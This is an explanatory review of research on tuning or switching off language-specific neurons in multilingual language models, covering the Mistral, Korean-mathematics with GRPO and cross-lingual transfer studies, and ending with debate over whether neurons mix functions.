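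### Training on a few hundred documents

For the training experiment, Zhao and colleagues switched to the base version of Mistral 7B, which has had no instruction tuning. They made a separate model for each language by training it to predict the next word in 100, 200, 400 or 800 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. They updated only that language's neurons, around 0.1% of all parameters. The aim was mainly to improve understanding and writing, so their published training script has separate settings for the early and last layers. The method doesn't teach mathematics directly.

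The average gains for German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian were 4.4 points in reading (XQuAD), 4.3 in everyday knowledge (X-CSQA), 3.4 in mathematics (MGSM) and 2.3 in summarisation (XLSum). Results were worse with 800 articles than with 400. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to Wikipedia and suggest mixing in textbooks or other websites, but did not test this. Later experiments on twelve underrepresented languages found that more text is not always harmful.

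They also trained models on 400 articles each in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili. The scores below are averages over several tests, and the English figure after training is itself an average over the four trained models:

| Language | Before | Random neurons trained | Language's neurons trained | Gap to English before | Gap to English after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 | | |
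| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 | 15.5 | 16.1 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 | 26.0 | 27.7 |

Tuning closed 26% of the gap to the original English score for Vietnamese and 7% for Swahili. But English, which was in none of the training text, gained 3.5 points, more than any of the four languages, so the gap widened in all of them. Results were similar for the better-supported languages, with an average gain of 3.6 points in the tuned language and 3.7 in English.

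Zhao and colleagues say their averages cover all four tests, but the original MGSM has no Vietnamese or Arabic version. For these two languages, they must have either added a translation or averaged over fewer tests.

Training random neurons on the same articles brought no gain in any of the four languages, so the choice of neurons seems to matter, though not necessarily because of their link to a language. PLND selects neurons with a large effect on a layer's output. Most random neurons have a small effect, so training them the same amount may change the model less. A stricter control would train equally influential neurons from another language, for example German neurons on Swahili text. The study has no such control, and it doesn't compare neuron tuning with LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same articles. In a different setup, Mondal and colleagues later found no advantage for language-specific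 neurons over random ones.

The results also have no error bars, so readers can't judge how much they would vary between runs. Zhao and colleagues chose both the articles and the control neurons at random, but in the published paper's checklist they justify the missing error bars by writing "There is no randomness in our experiments". A gain of 3.4 points on MGSM is eight or nine more correct answers out of 250 in each language. The gains are unlikely to be pure chance, since they recur across tests and languages, but a second draw of articles could easily have given noticeably different numbers.

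### Whether the other languages stay the same

Zhao and colleagues state that tuning one language's neurons does not affect performance in other languages. However, the main text gives results only for the tuned language and English. The appendices cover overlap between neuron sets, the models' original scores and the full deactivation results, but give no scores for non-target languages after training. The deactivation tables also list only English and the language whose neurons were deactivated. The only evidence for the claim is therefore the English scores, which did change after tuning.

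The English gain looks like evidence against neurons having distinct responsibilities for each language, although the researchers treat it as a sign that they do. If Swahili neurons served only Swahili, training them would not have changed the English results. More likely, the selected neurons also matter for English, and training them improved something general, perhaps how a base model without instruction tuning responds to test questions. Part of the Swahili gain may then be general too. Other languages might also have benefited, but training that can improve English by accident could just as easily damage another language, such as French.

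Fine-tuning for translation provides some indirect evidence on this. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared copies of a model trained separately on different language pairs and found that they used their feed-forward neurons in almost the same proportions, with a similarity typically above 0.98 out of 1 in the middle and upper layers. Training on different languages had changed largely the same neurons. But the measure covers all the neurons in a layer, so it could miss a distinct group as small as 0.1% of the neurons.

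How much the neurons for different languages overlap may also depend on the model. Zhao and colleagues found much less overlap in BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of the more evenly multilingual BLOOM, than in Mistral or Vicuna. Tuning one language's neurons might be safer in BLOOMZ, but they ran the training only on Mistral.

### Later evidence on working through English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) later tested the hypothesis on larger models and longer texts. They had four models write sentences in several languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. The Mandarin results are the clearest because Mandarin and English have no words spelled alike. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma 2 27B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual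 of the four. It appeared mostly for nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, it seldom appeared for grammatical words such as prepositions and articles.

Schut and colleagues also intervened on the models, which is stronger evidence than decoding alone. They computed vectors that push a model towards a topic, such as animals, and added them while the model wrote in another language. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than those computed from sentences in the language the model was writing. The source language should have made little difference if the middle layers processed all languages the same way.

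*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined cases where the middle layers of Aya 23 and Llama 3.1 already held the right answer in a language other than the requested one. These answers came in a mix of well-supported languages, most often English, and the mix was largely the same whatever the target language. Other research describes concepts that belong to no particular language. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. Both results are more consistent with a shared space that leans towards English than with literal translation.

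The apparent strength of the lean toward English depends on the measurement method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same internal vectors in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens assigned a lot of probability to English. A method that matches each vector to the language whose typical vectors it most resembles showed much less English and more of the language in use. The difference was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. Nobody knows which method better reflects the model's computation, but Zhao and colleagues' decoding evidence came from the kind of method that shows more English.

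Information about the input language doesn't disappear in the middle layers, either. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a simple classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the sentence vectors at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) stayed between 0.88 and 0.91 across the layers. When they compared translations of the same sentences, the vectors grouped by language far more than by meaning. This rules out the idea that the model discards the input language after the first few layers, at least at this small size. But the model could still solve the problem in a shared form while its vectors carry a record of the language, so the result doesn't refute the weaker version of the hypothesis.

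Tuning neurons on Wikipedia articles could plausibly help a model read questions in a weaker language, so it matters how much of that language's deficit comes from reading rather than from the reasoning that follows. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) checked whether models' written solutions to word problems used the right numbers from the question, had correct intermediate results and reached the right answer. An increase of one standard deviation in a language's resources went with 38% higher odds of reading the numbers correctly, 57% higher odds of correct intermediate results and more than double the odds of a correct final answer. Some of the reason the gap grows at each stage is that a misread number makes the later steps wrong too, but poor reading is still a real part of the deficit.

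## Tuning Korean neurons for mathematics and self-correction

Zhao and colleagues trained on Wikipedia articles, so any gain in mathematics was a by-product. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) targeted mathematics directly. They tuned 100 Korean neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to word problems, then applied reinforcement learning. After the tuning alone, both models solved competition problems in Korean almost as well as the originals did in English. This is the most direct test so far of whether tuning language-specific neurons can improve reasoning. The gains were large, but most also appeared when the researchers trained the models on the same solutions without selecting neurons.

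### Where Korean mathematics goes wrong

The mathematics problems come from HRM8K, a benchmark of 8,011 questions in parallel Korean and English versions. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (Ko, Son and Choi, 2025) introduced the benchmark and used it to test whether models struggle with understanding the Korean question or with reasoning in Korean. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 40% when both the question and the solution were in Korean. Its average rose only to 41% when it was asked to reason in English, but to 51% when the question was also in English. Most of the deficit in Korean therefore seems to come from understanding the question.

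Kim and colleagues also tested self-correction, the ability to notice and fix a mistake in a solution. They gave each model a problem with a wrong solution, told it to check for errors, and counted how often it reached the right answer. Llama scored 67.84% in English and 34.66% in Korean. It scored 40.81% with English instructions and a Korean problem, so here too the language of the problem mattered more than the language of the instructions.

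They also measured how hard the models found it to produce a given reference solution of T tokens:

difficulty = −(1/T) Σᵢ log P(token i | prompt, earlier tokens)

A low value means that the model gave a high probability to the solution's wording. On MLLU, an exam of general knowledge, Llama's values were similar in the two languages, 2.2 in English and 2.5 in Korean. On GSM8K they were 2.1 in English and 4.6 in Korean. When the researchers removed the prompt, which contained the problem, the GSM8K value rose to 2.8 in English but only to 4.7 in Korean. Seeing the Korean problem must help more than this small rise suggests, because Llama answers 57% of the Korean GSM8K problems correctly. The high Korean values may partly reflect wording unlike what the model would normally produce.

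Kim and colleagues base their case for changing the Korean neurons on a plot of the neurons' activity. In Llama's early layers, a smaller share of them was active on mathematics and self-correction than on general text. Kim and colleagues adopt Zhao's hypothesis that early layers convert other languages into something English-like, and conclude that the Korean neurons do this poorly for mathematics. But mathematical text is full of digits and equations, which look the same in every language, so Korean neurons would have less to respond to even if they worked perfectly. The paper doesn't compare Korean problems that contain many symbols with equally difficult ones written mostly in words, which would help separate the two explanations.

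### Switching off 100 neurons

To find the Korean neurons, the researchers used PLND, which ranks neurons by how much a layer's output changes without them. They kept the neurons that ranked in the top 1% on every Korean text. This typically gave 300 to 500 neurons in the smaller models. They then switched off 100 at a time and repeated the self-correction test. Scores are in percent:

| Problems and neurons switched off | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
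|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 67.84 | 73.38 | 82.38 |
| Korean, none | 34.66 | 39.33 | 68.57 |
| Korean, random neurons | 34.61 | 38.99 | 73.97 |
| Korean, Korean neurons in middle layers | 26.91 | 30.77 | 64.38 |
| Korean, Korean neurons in early layers | 8.80 | 13.85 | 26.05 |

Llama's Korean score fell by about three-quarters when it lost 100 early neurons. These neurons clearly matter for the task, but the test doesn't establish that they matter because they are specific to Korean. The random neurons used for comparison seem to have come from the middle layers, so the two groups differ in depth as well as type. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so damage to early layers could do more harm whichever neurons are involved. PLND also selects influential neurons, which would further widen the gap between the two results.

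The table doesn't include an English score with the same 100 neurons turned off, which would help show whether they are specific to Korean. If English fell as far as Korean, the neurons would be generally important instead. The earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because removing a language's neurons from the early layers lowered the English score on a reading test by only about one point. Kim and colleagues describe the neurons as important for handling Korean input, but say that they are not active only for Korean.

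Turning off random neurons raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 5.4 points. There is no obvious reason why this should make a model better at correcting mistakes, and the paper doesn't offer one. The test may be noisy, since a small disturbance can change the answers to many borderline problems. If an arbitrary change can move the score by 5.4 points, the 4.2-point loss from turning off middle-layer Korean neurons in the same model may also be noise. The 42.5-point loss from turning off the early-layer ones is much too large to dismiss in this way.

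### Solutions that move from English to Korean

The training problems came from *MathDial* (2023), a collection of tutoring conversations about GSM8K word problems. Human teachers wrote one side of each conversation, and a language model played the student. To get realistic mistakes, the project had ChatGPT solve each problem 50 times and kept the most common wrong answer. After further filtering, 1,131 problems remained.

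Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write solutions that contain a mistake, point it out and correct it. In one example, Bruno wants two and a half dozen pens. The solution calculates two dozen as 24, then adds 18 for another one and a half dozen to get 42. It continues with a remark that something is off and a rereading of the phrase as 2.5 dozen, which gives 2.5 × 12 = 30 pens.

Each solution in the tuning data begins in English, continues in a mixture of English and Korean, and ends in Korean. In the mixed part, the languages alternate even within a sentence, so an English word such as "dozen" can appear with Korean grammar around it. Each training example contains all three parts, and the model learns to predict them token by token, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

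For each model, the researchers picked 100 Korean neurons at random from the early layers, roughly those below the twelfth, and trained only their weights. If a neuron is one row or column of a matrix, as in PLND, 100 neurons have about 410,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.005% of the model. LoRA at the size used in the paper trains more than a million weights for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

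Self-correction generally improved with more data but dipped slightly at 1,000 solutions, the largest amount tested, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Solutions that began in Korean and ended in English worked much less well than solutions in the opposite order. The researchers suggest that starting in English gives the early layers a target for translation. But they concede that GPT-4.1 may write worse solutions when it has to begin in Korean, so the order itself might not be the cause.

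The difference may also arise because a model trained on the English-first solutions learns to work out the answer in English before writing any Korean. This could raise its scores even if its internal handling of Korean stayed much the same.

### How much of the gap closed

On Korean GSM8K, tuning raised Llama's score from 57.47 to 74.89, compared with 79.45 in English before tuning. The share of the gap closed is therefore

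(74.89 − 57.47) / (79.45 − 57.47) = 17.42 / 21.98 = 79%

The table gives the same calculation for the other tests, alongside results for continual pre-training on the same solutions. MATH contains competition problems, and Omni-MATH contains olympiad problems.

| Model and test | Korean, untrained | Continual pre-training | Neuron tuning | English, untrained | Gap closed by pre-training | Gap closed by neuron tuning |
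|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 57.47 | 74.50 | 74.89 | 79.45 | 77% | 79% |
| Llama, MATH | 31.20 | 44.87 | 47.25 | 48.11 | 81% | 95% |
| Llama, Omni-MATH | 11.73 | 13.93 | 15.03 | 16.08 | 51% | 76% |
| Llama, self-correction | 34.66 | 40.99 | 43.17 | 67.84 | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 66.41 | 76.34 | 79.69 | 81.35 | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 50.36 | 66.64 | 68.54 | 68.87 | 88% | 98% |
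| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 18.96 | 30.81 | 31.19 | 27.29 | 142% | 147% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-correction | 39.33 | 49.81 | 55.42 | 73.38 | 31% | 47% |

Neuron tuning performed best in every row, but continual pre-training achieved most of the gain. On GSM8K, Llama gained 17.4 points from neuron tuning and 17.0 from continual pre-training, a difference of about five problems out of 1,319. The difference on MATH was larger, nearly 70 problems out of 2,885. For Qwen, continual pre-training produced three-quarters of the GSM8K gain and nine-tenths of the MATH gain. Training on the solutions therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The rest might come from the choice of neurons or from a difference in training settings. The paper's appendix lists learning rates for continual pre-training and LoRA but none for neuron tuning.

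LoRA, single-layer tuning and preference training all scored lower than continual pre-training. LoRA raised Llama's GSM8K score to 69.08 but left self-correction almost unchanged, at 35.10.

None of these comparisons includes a control that tunes 100 random neurons, so the small advantage over continual pre-training could come from updating very few weights, which limits how much a model can overfit to 1,000 examples. If so, tuning any influential neurons in the early layers might work as well. The deactivation test can't replace this control, because a neuron that a model depends on isn't necessarily a good one to train.

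Self-correction improved least, even though the training solutions demonstrated it. Llama's tuned score was still almost 25 points below its English score. The self-correction test also used *MathDial*, and in its published split, about 60% of the test problems also appear in the training set. Kim and colleagues don't describe how they separated the two sets. If they used the published split, the models had already seen many of the test problems in training, and the true gain may be even smaller.

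After training, Qwen scored higher on Omni-MATH in Korean than it had in English before training, so the share of the gap closed exceeds 100%. The training may have improved mathematics in both languages. All the other training methods in the paper also raised Qwen's Korean score above the English score of 27.29, so this explanation doesn't depend on Korean neurons. Kim and colleagues report no English mathematics scores after tuning, so the table may overstate the gap closed, as in the distillation experiment by Heo and colleagues.

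Kim and colleagues almost certainly copied the untrained models' scores from Ko and colleagues instead of measuring them again. The GSM8K, MATH and Omni-MATH scores match to two decimal places for both models in Korean and English, even though Ko and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, while Kim and colleagues say they always took the most probable token and averaged over three runs. Part of the apparent gain could therefore come from a change in how the models generated their answers. This doesn't affect the comparison between neuron tuning and continual pre-training, which went through the same evaluation.

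### Getting there by translation

Ko and colleagues also tried two ways to raise Qwen2.5-7B's Korean performance to its English level without selecting any neurons. In the first, which needed no training, they prompted the model to translate each Korean question into English and then had it solve the translation. The second was full fine-tuning on 130,000 examples that explain and solve the question in English, then translate the solution into Korean.

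| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean question, Korean solution | none | 66.41 | 50.36 | 18.96 |
| Translate the question first | none | 79.53 | 70.78 | 28.86 |
| Full fine-tuning by Ko and colleagues | 130,000 | 80.06 | 68.53 | 27.19 |
| Neuron tuning by Kim and colleagues | up to 1,000 | 79.69 | 68.54 | 31.19 |

Neuron tuning matched the full fine-tuning with less than 1% as many examples. But prompting alone did about as well on GSM8K and somewhat better on MATH. Even before tuning, the model could solve these problems once it had translated them into English. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' view that training should draw out existing ability rather than add new ability. It also means that the model can score highly on Korean questions without changes to the neurons that process Korean.

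Translating the question, solving it and translating the solution back used an average of 11,764 tokens per problem, compared with 2,202 for answering directly in Korean, with each output token counted as three input tokens. Tuning would be worthwhile if it avoided this increase. However, the tuning data present a solution in English, then in mixed text and then in Korean, so the tuned model may also write long answers. The paper doesn't report the length of these answers or how much of each is in Korean.

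### Reinforcement learning before and after tuning

Kim and colleagues set out to learn whether a model needs some ability in Korean before reinforcement learning can help. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and learns from the differences between them. Here it wrote eight. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. Marking off the reasoning in the required format earned another point, and failing to do so lost one. For an answer with score rᵢ, the training signal is

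advantage = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all eight answers follow the format and two are correct. The correct ones score 3 and the others −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.73. The correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is why reinforcement learning may do little for a model that almost never succeeds or shows the behaviour its trainers want.

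The researchers ran GRPO on each model before and after neuron tuning. To measure self-correction, they took 100 problems from each test that the model had got wrong, showed it the wrong solutions, and checked whether it found the mistake and reached the right answer. All figures are for Korean:

| Model and test | Accuracy gain from GRPO, untuned | Accuracy gain from GRPO, tuned | Self-correction after GRPO, untuned | Self-correction after GRPO, tuned |
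|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | +1.1 | +4.3 | 4% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | +0.2 | +2.7 | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +1.4 | +5.9 | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | +0.2 | +3.2 | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +2.7 | +4.0 | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | +3.4 | +8.7 | 29% | 68% |

The accuracy gains were larger after tuning in every row, even though the tuned models had less room to improve. If those gains are measured from the tuned scores, Llama reached about 79.2% on Korean GSM8K and 50.0% on MATH, close to or slightly above the untrained model's English results.

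The jump in self-correction is harder to credit to reinforcement learning, because the models had already been tuned on solutions in which a mistake is followed by a pause and a correction. The table has no measurement between the two stages, so it doesn't show how much of Llama's rise from 6% to 71% happened before GRPO. Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO on versions of Llama trained by the other methods. All the versions improved on GSM8K, but all except the neuron-tuned one had trouble correcting their own errors on MATH. This is the paper's best evidence that neuron tuning prepares a model for GRPO better than other training on the same data, though it comes from only one model.

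Qwen3-8B rarely corrected itself on GSM8K, even after tuning. The researchers suggest that it can solve most of these problems without needing to revise. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the sample, which consisted of problems the model had got wrong.

The paper concludes more broadly that reinforcement learning alone does little for a model without enough ability in Korean, compared with its effect in English. The results tables for GRPO contain only Korean tests, so they don't show how much the same training would have improved English. The training also made only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate.

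A study with longer training got a different result. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO for 500 steps to nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, using computer-generated tasks in arithmetic, logic and geometry, none of them in Korean. After training on English tasks alone, with a reward for reasoning in English, the models gained an average of 9.7 points on unfamiliar tasks in Korean and 9.1 on the same tasks in English. This doesn't contradict the small gains for Llama 3.1, because these were mostly newer models working on different problems. But it shows that a model's Korean doesn't always need strengthening before reinforcement learning can help, at least if the model is allowed to reason in English.

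Preparing a model before reinforcement learning can still help, even without targeting specific neurons. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to solve and explain word problems in Swahili, applying LoRA to both the attention and feed-forward layers. GRPO alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.8% to 51.2%, the 14-billion model's from 52.8% to 53.6%, and the 32-billion model's from 32.0% to 68.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on about 2,300 Swahili problems before GRPO added a further 6.4, 12.0 and 2.0 points, although the last gain is within the margin of error on a test of 250 questions.

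The biggest model's very large gain may partly reflect learning the answer format, because the scoring rejected a correct number if it had a dollar sign in front. The other two models still show the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, in which supervised examples make later reinforcement learning more effective. Lundin and colleagues selected no neurons, so this pattern alone is not evidence for neuron tuning.

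### Effects outside Korean mathematics

Changing so few weights is attractive mainly because the model should keep its other abilities. Kim and colleagues tested this in English with MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After neuron tuning, the reported changes on general tasks were between −0.1 and +0.9 points. Tuning a whole layer lowered Llama's score by 3.7 points and Qwen's by 4.4, and preference training lowered them by 2.9 and 4.2. But continual pre-training raised the scores by 0.2 and 0.4 points, so on this evidence training only 100 neurons was no safer for English than that broader method. The paper gives no figure for LoRA.

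Korean was the only target language, and the researchers acknowledge that the method might not carry over to other languages or to other kinds of reasoning. They also didn't test the tuned models on any third language.

When Ko and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Korean mathematics, the effects on other languages were uneven. The model's MGSM score barely changed in English, from 90.8 to 90.0, and rose in Telugu from 31.2 to 48.8, but it fell in Thai from 76.4 to 71.6 and in Swahili from 18.4 to 14.8. The Thai and Swahili losses are only 12 and 9 questions out of 250, so chance may explain part of them. Full fine-tuning changed every weight in the model, and tuning only 100 neurons may do less harm to other languages, but an English exam can't show whether it does.

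## A failed attempt to transfer tasks from English

Both training studies so far used text in the language they meant to improve. Mondal and colleagues tried the harder problem of raising a model's scores on a task in one language without any examples of the task in that language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples, then tried to raise the scores in Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese through the neurons tied to those languages. This almost never worked, and they published the results in 2025 at a workshop for negative findings.

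They used two tasks, XNLI and XQuAD. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For XNLI, they trained on 100,000 English pairs. XQuAD, which Zhao and colleagues also used, is a reading test in which each answer is a stretch of text from a passage. They selected neurons with LAPE and, separately, with their own percentile method.

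### Replacing activations with a constant

The first experiment changed the neurons only at test time. For each neuron, the researchers computed the mean, 90th percentile and 10th percentile of its activations on Wikipedia text in the target language. While the model answered questions in that language, they replaced the neuron's activation with one of these values or with zero. Suppose a Vietnamese neuron's activation averages 0.4 on Vietnamese text and exceeds 1.5 on a tenth of tokens. Using the 90th percentile would set its activation to 1.5 on every token.

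On XNLI, only seven of the 48 combinations of model, selection method, language and replacement value raised the score. The largest gain was 0.6 points, for Vietnamese in Mistral, and neither Hindi nor Urdu gained more than 0.4. The largest loss was also for Vietnamese in Mistral, where setting the neurons chosen by the percentile method to their 10th percentile lowered the score from 80.5% to 40.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

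Results on XQuAD varied much more. These are exact-match scores, the percentage of answers identical to the reference, for neurons chosen by LAPE:

| Model and language | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| Llama, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 40 | 13 | 11 |
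| Mistral, Hindi | 38 | 35 | 37 | 22 | 36 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 47 | 24 | 0 | 14 | 24 |

Exact match overstates how much Llama got worse in Chinese. It fell from 56 to 10, but the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer, fell only from 77.5 to 62.8. Mistral's exact match in Chinese was 0, but its F1 was 61.6. The models were apparently still finding roughly the right part of the passage and returning slightly too much or too little of it. Mistral's scores were far worse when the 10th percentile was applied to the neurons that the percentile method had chosen. Exact match fell to 0 in all three languages, and F1 fell to between 6.5 and 17.0.

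A few replacements did seem to help. Setting the Chinese neurons that the percentile method identified in Llama to their mean raised exact match from 56 to 61. The same replacement on LAPE neurons, a largely different set, had caused the fall to 10. But no replacement value helped consistently across languages and models, so a user would have to find a good combination by trial and error, using test questions in the target language. The replacement tables have no random-neuron control, so they don't show how much of the damage comes from overwriting these particular neurons.

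### The perplexity matrix

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the average of −log P per token, the quantity that Kim and colleagues called difficulty. Mondal and colleagues measured how switching off one language's neurons affects prediction in every language:

change(i, j) = perplexity on language j with the neurons of language i set to zero − normal perplexity on j

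These values form a matrix. The diagonal shows the damage to each neuron set's own language, and the other cells show the damage to other languages. If the neurons served only their own language, the cells off the diagonal would all be close to zero. Mondal and colleagues found that zeroing raised perplexity significantly, and conclude that language-specific neurons often lack independence. Some spillover is unsurprising, because *Language Arithmetics* found that related languages share neurons in the same two models. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) strengthened LAPE neurons instead of removing them, and found that intervening on another language's neurons usually lowered performance, though perplexity and translation improved in a few cases between closely related languages.

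Subtracting perplexities makes the cells hard to compare. A rise from 5 to 10 and a rise from 50 to 55 both count as 5, though the first doubles the perplexity and the second increases it by 10%. Languages can start from very different perplexities, partly because the model splits words into more tokens in some languages than in others. A ratio would be a fairer measure of which language was harmed most.

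More surprisingly, zeroing raised perplexity without a matching fall in XNLI scores, which never dropped by more than 1.6 points. Mondal and colleagues take this as evidence that setting a neuron to zero doesn't really switch it off. But their XQuAD results conflict with this. Zeroing LAPE neurons lowered exact match in all six rows of the table, by 9 to 33 points. For Hindi, in both models, it lowered scores much more than using the 10th percentile did. Their claim holds for XNLI and for neurons chosen by the percentile method, where zeroing lowered XQuAD scores by at most 5 points.

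The tasks may explain the difference, as they may for the multiple-choice exams that Le and Li used. A model could become much worse at predicting the next Vietnamese word and still recognise a contradiction, as XNLI requires. XQuAD is more vulnerable to that loss because its answers are pieces of text in the target language.

### Tuning the neurons on English examples

The second experiment trained the neurons with a form of LoRA in which a mask, M, limits the usual correction BA to the selected neurons:

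W′ = W + M ⊙ (BA)

where M has a 1 for every weight that belongs to a selected neuron and a 0 everywhere else. In a layer with three neurons, of which only the second is selected, BA contains a change for all three, but M erases the first and third. This is more restrictive than training the neurons' weights directly. Row i of BA is row i of B multiplied by A, so the changes to all the neurons in a matrix are mixtures of the same 64 rows of A.

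The researchers trained the English neurons, the target language's neurons, or both, always on English examples. These are Llama's XNLI scores with LAPE neurons and no replacement at test time:

| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| English and target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |

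Training the neurons didn't improve the scores, and the choice of neurons made a difference of at most 0.2 points. Randomly selected neurons gave similar results. Adding test-time replacement to the tuned models didn't help either; the best score in Urdu was 70.6.

But the design made any benefit hard to see, because the researchers also trained the attention layers and the classification head, the small final component that outputs one of the three labels, in every condition. The experiment therefore tested whether neuron tuning adds anything to a model that has already learned the task through training these other components. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that attention tuning was probably sufficient. A more informative comparison would freeze the attention layers and train only the head and the selected neurons, with random neurons as the control.

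The neuron updates were also comparatively small. When Mondal and colleagues applied LAPE to seven widely spoken languages, it assigned only about 145 of Llama's roughly 459,000 neurons to English and between 900 and 1,400 to each of the others. The learning rate on XNLI was one millionth, fifty times lower than on XQuAD, which further limited how much the neurons could change.

English training data is a particularly poor way to train Vietnamese neurons. In the feed-forward formula, neuron j adds its activation aⱼ times the vector dⱼ, so the training signal for that vector is

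gradient for dⱼ = aⱼ × gradient for the layer's output

Most of the Vietnamese neurons that LAPE selects will have small activations on English sentences, so training on those sentences will barely change them. Zhao and colleagues' gains on XQuAD are consistent with this result, because they trained each language's neurons on articles in that language, where those neurons are active.

The selected neurons may also have been too late in the model. In Llama, nearly three-quarters of those for the six non-English languages were in the last ten of 32 layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes neurons that move a language's representations into a shared space from neurons that move them back out. Most of the second type were language-specific, unlike most of the first. If that's right, LAPE mainly finds neurons that help the model write Vietnamese, while XNLI depends on understanding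 it. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) responded to the negative result by studying neurons that languages share instead.

Neither XNLI nor XQuAD needs several steps of reasoning. XNLI requires one judgement about two sentences, and the answers in XQuAD are already in the passage. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether tuning neurons can improve performance in mathematics, where a model has to produce a long solution and errors accumulate.

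### Whether neurons mix functions

Mondal and colleagues explain their results by arguing that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron has several unrelated functions. If a Hindi neuron also helps the model compare two sentences, overwriting it to strengthen Hindi damages the comparison. They cite earlier research for this idea but didn't examine what the individual neurons do.

This was a standard view in 2025. Its most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish this view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence.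 According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. If a neuron had one job when positive and a different one when negative, both poles would count toward the 90%, but forcing the neuron to a positive value would stop it from doing the second job. So the estimate doesn't mean that 90% of neurons are safe to overwrite.

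The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which a researcher could count as one job or two. The choice matters a great deal for language editing. A neuron that responds to the same idiom in Hindi and Urdu may have a single clear job, but changing it for Hindi would also change the model's Urdu.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author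 of the fourth Gospel. The finding only covers concepts added at the same time, so a neuron could still help with Vietnamese grammar in one sentence and with comparing claims in another.

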